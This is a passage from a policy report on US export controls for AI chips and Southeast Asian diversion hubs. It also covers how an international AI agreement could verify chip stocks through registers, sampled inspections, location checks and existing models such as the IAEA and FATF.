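If Washington keeps the promise, ordinary Vietnamese buyers could receive chips without a licence, unless the commerce secretary adds Vietnam to the new list. Vietnam has the lowest Peddling Peril Index score of the eight hubs compared earlier, at 394, while Singapore has the highest and needs licences. Known diversion through Vietnam is small, but so were its chip imports, and exempting a country from licences may increase both.

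In February 2026 BIS removed Cambodia from D:5, following the White House's decision in October 2025 to lift the arms embargo, according to Thompson Hine's *BIS Amends the EAR to Remove Arms Embargo Designation on Cambodia* (2026). The D:5 list also determines which countries' companies face the headquarters test and the control on remote access. A diplomatic decision about weapons therefore changed the rules for Cambodian companies that buy or rent AI chips in any country.

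### Countries or buyers

Instead of listing countries, a government can judge each buyer, as the United States already does to some extent. The headquarters test depends on who owns the buyer, wherever it operates, and the remote access control in the November rule depends on who uses the data centre. Since January 2026, BIS has also reviewed some exports to China case by case, on conditions that include screening remote users.

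Judging individual buyers is attractive because diversion seems to be concentrated in a few companies. Two entries, the front company in the Supermicro case and Megaspeed, make up about nine-tenths of Epoch AI's list of known allegations. A country rule also burdens every other buyer. The gap between Chinese and Malaysian records of their server trade equals 28 per cent of the value of the graphics processors that Malaysia imported from Taiwan over sixteen months. Even if the entire gap came from diverting those imports, a complete ban would have blocked more than two lawful chips for each diverted one. A licence requirement is milder than a ban, but it still delays the lawful chips too.

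Officials usually learn which buyers are untrustworthy only after the chips have shipped. BIS blacklisted Megaspeed and six related firms on 24 November 2026, two years after the Commerce Department opened its inquiry. A new company has no history to check. ALX Solutions, for example, was founded 20 days after the licence requirement for its goods began. A country rule makes such a company apply before it receives anything, and the application creates a record that investigators can use later.

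Suppose that 200 companies in a country order advanced chips in a year and ten of them are fronts. Reviewers refuse 70 per cent of the fronts they examine and 5 per cent of the honest companies. If every buyer needs a licence, they refuse seven fronts and nine or ten honest companies. If only buyers with warning signs need one, and 30 buyers have them, including six fronts, reviewers refuse about four fronts and one honest company. Requiring a licence for every buyer therefore stops about three more fronts, but it adds 170 applications and about eight wrongful refusals. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many chips a front would take and how well fronts hide their warning signs. The comparison also assumes that reviewers examine 200 applications as carefully as 30, which an understaffed agency may not manage.

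Smugglers can evade either kind of rule by lying. In Operation Gatekeeper, straw buyers allegedly invented customers in places such as Taiwan and Thailand. With Thailand now on the list, a smuggler can invent a customer in India instead to avoid review. A hidden Chinese owner can get around the headquarters test by listing a local person as the owner on the company register.

A rule that covers a whole country can also put more pressure on its government than a rule about one company. The UAE's 2007 law and Malaysia's 2025 chip permit both followed American pressure. But the pressure works only if Washington rewards better enforcement. Malaysia adopted the permit and seized servers twice, yet it was still put on the same list as Thailand and Singapore, neither of which has a similar permit. Unless Washington says what a country must do to be removed from the list, other governments may conclude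 that reform makes little difference.

The assessments of Malaysia and Singapore are too uncertain to put one country in a better tier than the other, but regulators could reasonably use them to decide how much proof a buyer must supply. Malaysia is weakest at detecting diversion, so a licence for a Malaysian site could require serial numbers, repeated inspections and notice before anyone moves a server. Part of Singapore's problem is sales of chips that never enter the country, so a licence there could require proof of delivery to the final site. Location checks built into the chips would make such proof cheaper to supply. A buyer in a country with a bad score would then face more checks but would still get chips if it met the conditions.

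### Costs and replies

The heaviest immediate burden may come from the control on remote access, which applies in every country. It covers data centres that supply more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies from China and other embargoed countries. That is about 760 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers, which would need roughly one megawatt. By one industry estimate, about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market, so the control could cover most large operators with Chinese tenants unless they qualify for the recommender exemption. According to Morrison Foerster, linked sites count together, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by dividing one tenant among several connected buildings.

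Operators that already provided such services have 90 days from the rule's start, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Many signed their contracts when BIS's opinions supported them. BIS concluded in 2009 that its regulations did not cover providing computing power remotely, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

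The country list has probably also disrupted business. Nvidia reportedly halted AI server shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries. Many financing deals for Malaysian data centres have stalled, though the Megaspeed affair broke at about the same time and may explain some of them.

Singapore's digital and trade ministries said they were studying the details, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026), and Ang adds that the government was discussing them with American officials. Within days the prime minister described a mechanism for sharing information with the United States. Malaysia told data centres to comply, asked Washington which firms had imported chips, and began reviewing past shipments. Indonesia began by examining the possible effects, while analysts there warned about investment and data centre operations, according to CNA's *US AI chip export curbs* (2026).

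None of these three governments refused to cooperate. Their answers are early and partly defensive, since each hopes to keep its data-centre investment. Malaysia's review will be the easiest to judge, because it should be clear whether it has produced findings about particular shipments.

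## Country assessments as a basis for international AI agreements

The United States wrote the lists of countries that need licences for chips, and other governments choose how far to help enforce them. In an international agreement on AI safety, governments would instead bind themselves, for example by promising that nobody on their territory will train an AI system with more than a set amount of compute. Other members could rely on that promise only if they knew roughly where the large stocks of chips were. Each member would therefore have to account for its large stocks, stop unrecorded transfers, and let outsiders check.

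These duties only partly overlap with enforcing American export controls. A company in Johor that sells 1,000 restricted chips to Shenzhen without a licence breaks US law. Under an agreement that included Malaysia and China, the same sale could be lawful if both governments updated their records, and hiding it would be the offence. A government's willingness to enforce the two might also differ. Singapore declines to enforce other countries' unilateral controls but follows the international regimes, so it might well enforce a treaty it had signed.

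A state could keep accounts of chips much as states now do for uranium and plutonium:

expected stock = opening stock + chips made + chips imported − chips exported − chips scrapped

If the expected stock is 320,000 chips and inspectors count 305,000, the state has to explain the other 15,000. Nuclear inspectors call such a difference "material unaccounted for".

The amount a country holds when an agreement begins can be the hardest number to establish. In 1992 inspectors found that North Korea's first declaration of its plutonium did not match their own analysis, and within a year the country announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. For chips, the problem would be worst in China, where the owners of smuggled chips (perhaps 660,000 H100 equivalents, by Epoch AI's estimate) would have good reason to leave them out of a first declaration. An agreement would probably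 need an amnesty for chips smuggled before a set date.

### Four systems that already assess states

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a body of governments, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. A UN Security Council committee monitors how states implement Resolution 1540. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

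| System | Who assesses | On what evidence | With what consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA state evaluations | The agency's own staff | State declarations, inspections, satellite images, trade data, information from other states | Fewer routine inspections after a good conclusion; the agency's board can report a breach to the Security Council |
| FATF peer reviews | Experts from other governments | Laws, statistics, past cases, interviews during a visit | Published ratings; poor ones can put a country on the "grey list" |
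| Resolution 1540 reports | A Security Council committee and its experts | Mostly states' own reports and published laws | No rating and no automatic penalty; the committee matches states with offers of help |
| Chemical weapons inspections | OPCW inspectors | Declarations of chemicals and factories, checked on site | Members can suspend a state's rights, as they did with Syria's vote in 2021 |

Inspectors who only counted racks in registered data centres would not find an unregistered one. They would also need electricity records, satellite images and trade statistics. The IAEA had a similar problem with nuclear sites. Until the 1990s its inspectors concentrated on sites that states had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War they learned that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly in buildings close to the ones they inspected. The agency responded with the Additional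 Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to places a state has not declared.

The agency now plans its work for each state as a whole. It considers factors such as the competence of the national authority that keeps the accounts and how well the state cooperates. A weak authority does not disqualify a state.

Resolution 1540 applies to the most countries but has the least force. Nearly every state has reported at least once, but the committee says the tables it compiles from these reports do not measure compliance. Private rankings such as the Peddling Peril Index provide some of the evaluation that the committee does not.

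Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member may demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory. That member cannot refuse, and the OPCW's executive council can block the inspection only by a three-quarters vote. No member has used this power since the convention took effect in 1997. Governments may fear retaliation or the embarrassment of finding nothing. An AI agreement that relied on accusations by members could result in few or no inspections, so it would also need routine random checks.

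### Laws on paper and results

FATF offers the closest model for judging customs and police work, because it rates a country's laws separately from its results. Reviewers grade how well the laws meet each of 40 recommendations, from "non-compliant" to "compliant". They then give a rating of low, moderate, substantial or high for each of 11 outcomes, such as whether the authorities prosecute money launderers and confiscate criminal money. In the round of reviews that began in 2014, six low ratings for results were enough to start the process that can lead to the grey list, however good the country's laws were.

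Countries find it easier to change their laws than to get results from them. FATF's *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards* (2022) found that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactorily adopted the 40 recommendations, up from 36 per cent in 2012. Many still struggled to prosecute large cross-border cases and to stop criminals from using anonymous shell companies. These are also two of the main problems in chip enforcement.

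There is reasonable evidence that FATF's lists change what governments do. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse, 2019) found that listing significantly increased the number of states with laws on terrorist financing. FATF imposes few penalties itself, but international banks moved money away from listed countries. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an IMF working paper, estimated that grey-listing reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of its GDP. However, *Bank Secrecy in Offshore Centres and Capital Flows* (Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro, 2017) found no general effect of blacklisting on capital flows. Morse's result also concerns only the passage of laws, which governments may not enforce.

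It is much harder to test whether the ratings predict laundering, because nobody has a good measure of how much money criminals launder. Chip assessments have the same problem. Ronald Pol, a researcher on financial crime, has argued that even the ratings for results mostly reward activity, such as the number of investigations, rather than reductions in crime.

The diversion of sanctioned goods to Russia is close to what FATF rates, so it provides a rough test of FATF's grey list. Turkey was on the list when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and the United Arab Emirates was added days later. Both then saw very large increases in imports of Western goods. FATF removed the Emirates in February 2024 and Turkey that June. Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, which are in a customs union with Russia, were not on the list. The list therefore included two big trading hubs but missed the three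 countries where location mattered most, much as one would expect of a system that examines banks rather than border controls.

A chip agreement could likewise assess laws and results separately, using measures of results that are harder to inflate. Reviewers would check whether the state has a chip register and whether moving chips without reporting it is an offence. To assess results, they would measure the share of registered chips that inspectors find, the number of days between an inspection request and the visit, and the share of missing chips that the state reported before an inspector noticed.

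### Entry, inspections and aid

An agreement could use an assessment to decide which countries may join. Yes-or-no entry conditions would work better than a pass mark. They would cover whether the country has a register, whether its law forbids unrecorded transfers, and whether inspectors can get in. The estimated ranges for Malaysia and Singapore overlap almost entirely, so a threshold of 10 per cent of attempts stopped would sort the two countries almost at random.

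Strict conditions for membership might keep the weakest states out of an agreement, and diverters would want to route chips through them. The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses this problem by forbidding members to trade certain chemicals with non-members. The same rule might be more effective for chips, because a handful of companies make nearly all of the leading ones and a country outside the agreement could not easily buy them elsewhere.

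Uncertain estimates are better suited to deciding how often to inspect a country than whether to impose a ban, because mistakes do less harm. If assessors underrate a country, it receives more visits than it needs but no ban, and the visits produce data that correct the estimate. Every member, including those with the best ratings, would still need some random inspections, or people diverting chips would move to the countries inspectors trusted.

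Assessments can also guide aid. In Malaysia, for example, help with a customer register would probably achieve more than another course on export law. The Resolution 1540 committee, which arranges such help, has no rating that distinguishes unwilling governments from those that lack money or staff.

### How many racks to check

An inspector can learn a good deal without opening every rack. If 5 per cent of the racks on a register are missing, a rack chosen at random has a 95 per cent chance of being there. The chance that n randomly chosen racks are all there is 0.95 multiplied by itself n times. The inspector wants that chance to be no more than 5 per cent, which requires

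n = log(0.05) ÷ log(1 − share missing), rounded up

The required sample is 59 racks if 5 per cent are missing and 149 if 2 per cent are. The last column shows the required sample when inspectors fail to notice half of the missing racks, for instance because the owner has replaced them with replicas, as the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly did.

| Share of racks missing | Racks to check for a 95% chance of finding one | If inspectors overlook half of them |
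|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 2% | 149 | 299 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |

The number of racks inspectors need to check barely depends on the size of the site unless the site is small. If a data centre had only 200 racks and four were missing, inspectors would need to check 105.

The method works only if the inspector draws the sample from a register and reveals it on arrival. If the manager chooses the racks, or learns the list a week ahead, the result is worthless. The sample should also cover the whole country. If one of Malaysia's 117 data centres had sold all its racks, inspectors who visited ten sites at random would have had a 9 per cent chance of going there. If that site had held 5 per cent of the country's racks, a random national sample of 59 racks would have had a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of the missing ones, though inspectors might have had to travel to dozens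 of sites.

Inspectors can detect a large discrepancy with few checks. About 37 per cent of the chips that Megaspeed imported are unexplained. An inspector who had the serial numbers of all the imported chips and asked to see seven at random would have had a 96 per cent chance of picking at least one that was not at the company's sites. A missing chip would not have proved diversion, but it would have justified asking to see the rest.

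A clean result gives less assurance in a country with many chips. Finding all 59 racks suggests that fewer than 5 per cent are missing, but 5 per cent of a million chips is 50,000, enough to train a large model. The IAEA avoids this problem by setting its targets as fixed quantities, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly the amount needed for one bomb. If an agreement set its target at 10,000 H100e, and Malaysia had the 1.73 million that its data centres could run, inspectors would need to check 517 chips, still a manageable number, to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting that 10,000 were missing.

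Errors in the register are a bigger problem. If 1 per cent of entries are wrong for innocent reasons, such as a failed chip that someone replaced without telling the register, a sample of 149 has a 78 per cent chance of containing at least one. Inspectors would need time to trace each discrepancy before anyone accused the state of a violation.

### Treaty and verification proposals

The most detailed treaty draft of the past two years is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. Its proposed coalition, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations and require any cluster with more than 16 H100e of computing power, the equivalent of two eight-chip servers, to be in a monitored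 facility. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

The 16-chip threshold shows how much a strict agreement would require of national authorities. Random sampling could not enforce it, because inspectors would have to check about 300,000 chips to have a 95 per cent chance of noticing that 16 were missing from a stock of 1.73 million. The agreement would depend on customs officers, company records and informants to catch small transfers. Hubs differ most in these capacities, and assessors know least about them. A threshold in the thousands would better match what the evidence can support, but it would let a secret project gather more chips before crossing it.

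*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification, so that one layer may catch a violation that another misses. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. If each layer had a 30 per cent chance of catching a violation and all six were fully independent, there would be an 88 per cent chance that at least one caught it. In interdiction, by contrast, a failure at any one of four steps lets the shipment through. Many of the verification technologies do not exist yet or have not faced a determined attack, however, and a government that controlled the site, the staff and the network could weaken several layers at once. Assessing the country would therefore still matter, particularly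 whether employees could safely report violations.

All such schemes need a register of chips. It could begin at the factories and packaging plants, which are few, and record each chip's serial number, owner and site, and later its resale, failure or scrapping. CNAS's proposed registry and the data-centre law that Malaysia is considering would collect some of this information. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, plans to go further with a 2027 bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, verified before the chip could connect, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), a summary of an interview in MIT Technology Review. Such a licensing system would also serve as a register.

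### Location checks

A location check tests remotely whether a chip is at its registered location. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Johor receives the reply within 5 milliseconds of sending its message, the chip is at most 750 kilometres away, since the signal has to travel both ways. A reply from a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Johor, would take at least 17 milliseconds.

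*A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology in California, reports that early prototypes locate a chip only to within a few hundred miles. That is precise enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not Johor from neighboring Singapore or Hong Kong from Shenzhen. A chip in northern Vietnam could also be mistaken for one in China because the border is so close.

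CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* sets out the case against relying on these checks, including that a state that controls its networks could fool them with proxies or artificial delays. This objection seems overstated for the timing method, since a delay can only make a chip look farther away. Stealing the secret key is a more serious threat, because a cheap device in Johor could then answer for a chip in Shenzhen. CSIS also points out that many data centres deliberately keep machines off the internet and that large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, so a chip that doesn't respond hasn't necessarily been diverted.

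Inspectors can still use silence to decide which chips to check, which is how Tang and Tran think the signals should be used. Suppose a country has 100,000 chips, and 2,000 of them have been diverted abroad and stopped replying. If a tenth of the lawful chips are also silent in a given month, there are 11,800 silent chips, of which 17 per cent are diverted. An inspector who samples from the silent chips needs 17 checks for a 95 per cent chance of finding a diverted one, compared with 149 when sampling from all the chips.

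The financial cost is small. CSIS estimates that the firmware update would cost under $1 million and a worldwide network of 100 to 500 servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The upper figure is about the price of 30 AI servers. Damage to trust may be a bigger problem. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip, citing American claims that such chips could reveal their location or be disabled remotely. Nvidia denied that there were any backdoors.

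Like rack inspections, location checks don't show whether a chip's user is, for example, an American university or a Chinese military contractor, as CSIS notes.

### The Chip Security Act

The United States is close to requiring something of this kind. The Chip Security Act, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, would have required location verification on exported AI chips within 180 days, followed by a study of stronger measures. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser version. The committee's text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the commerce secretary up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" and counts periodic on-site audits as one, so the department could meet the requirement without any location signal. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, objects that "periodic" does not mean random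 or at short notice, so an owner could prepare for the audit.

The industry is divided, at least in private, over whether the tracking requirements are feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster, who co-sponsors the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him the company could meet them, though they put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not comment. Nvidia already has software that can indicate the country where some of its chips are running. According to Tang and Tran, it appears to work only on the Blackwell generation, so older chips such as the H100 would need other checks.

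As of 4 December 2026 the act was not law, but its chances were good. In July its supporters got it into a package of amendments to the Senate's annual defence bill (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). An amendment offered to the House bill in June (Huizenga, 2026) would have moved more slowly, beginning with an assessment of possible mechanisms. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding the act and two other chip bills to the final defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed and that the text could appear within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

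If the act passes, it could give an international agreement tested equipment, but not a neutral system. The March text applies the requirement to chips that companies export or move within foreign countries, so chips in American data centres would be exempt. The requirement would not cover Chinese-designed chips either.

### Objections

China is the main target of the present controls, and a broad agreement needs its consent. Beijing denounced the three chip bills in July, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). A Chinese official could reasonably see any rating of Malaysian customs as a tool for enforcing an embargo. An agreement could meet part of this objection by having an international body do the rating and judge only whether transfers are recorded, whatever their destination. The United States would then have to decide whether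 to let China buy chips that the US now withholds, in exchange for an account of where they go.

The H200 licences for China are a small trial of that bargain, and the early signs are discouraging. Tang and Tran consider the licence conditions hard to audit once the chips are in China. They also cite reports that Beijing approves some imports only if the buyer purchases Chinese chips as well, in a ratio of 70 to 30. More US monitoring gives China more reason to make its own chips, and those would enter an international register only if China put them there. An assessment method cannot remove this difficulty, so a first agreement might have to cover only the hubs and the countries that supply them.

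Critics can also say that great powers would escape scrutiny while smaller states submitted to it. The nuclear system is open to this criticism because the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers accept inspections only at sites they volunteer, while other members must declare all their nuclear material. An AI agreement on those terms would be nearly pointless, because the United States and China probably hold most of the chips. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better precedent. It put the same duties on every member, and international inspectors monitored the destruction of the American and Russian stockpiles, which was completed in 2023.

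Equal rules do not guarantee equal pressure, however. In 2016, FATF reviewers gave the United States their lowest grade for failing to record who really owns companies. Congress then passed a law requiring companies to report their owners, and FATF raised the grade in 2024. A year later, the Treasury exempted American companies from reporting. A small country that did this would have to worry about being put on the grey list and losing access to foreign banks. The American smuggling prosecutions suggest that anonymous American companies matter for chip controls too.

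The third worry is that scores become political. The World Bank ended its *Doing Business* ranking in 2021 after reviews found irregularities in the data for China and three other countries. A law firm's investigation described pressure from the Bank's leaders over China's position. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but never put it on either of its lists, despite repeated requests from Ukraine. Some governments, including Russia's, have objected to the IAEA's practice of evaluating whole states, arguing that it might let other countries' intelligence services influence the agency.

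No assessment design removes politics entirely, but some are less political than others. Ranking countries gives every government a reason to lobby for a higher rank, while the IAEA publishes conclusions without a ranking. A count of how many of 149 serial numbers inspectors found is harder to dispute than a panel's opinion of a country's customs service. Assessors could also publish their reasons, which BIS did not do for its list of five countries, and let the assessed state reply. A separate body could decide the consequences. Politics would still affect members' decisions about whether to punish a state that had failed, and the Security Council's record gives little reason for optimism about cases involving a permanent member.

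### Where the talks stand

The United States and China are talking about AI risk, but they are not publicly discussing counting chips. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to begin a new round of talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials argued the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

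The first session took place in September, alongside trade negotiations led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng. The two sides agreed to continue the talks and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). The state-run China Daily described the wider consultations as candid and constructive (2026, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*). President Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails at the same time (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

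Trump and President Xi Jinping then met in Washington, but the summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*). The governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for AI incidents (Reuters report, reproduced in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI*, 2026). The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account mentioned keeping AI under human control.

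An incident channel doesn't require either side to open a data centre to inspection or reveal how many chips it has, which is probably why it came first. It could still carry some of the relevant information if the two governments chose to treat the loss of several thousand chips as an incident.

Britain wants a broader agreement. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. The G20 includes the United States and China, as well as Indonesia and Brazil, two of the five countries on the new American list. Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand are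 not members, so the states whose chip records matter most to an agreement would need a separate invitation.
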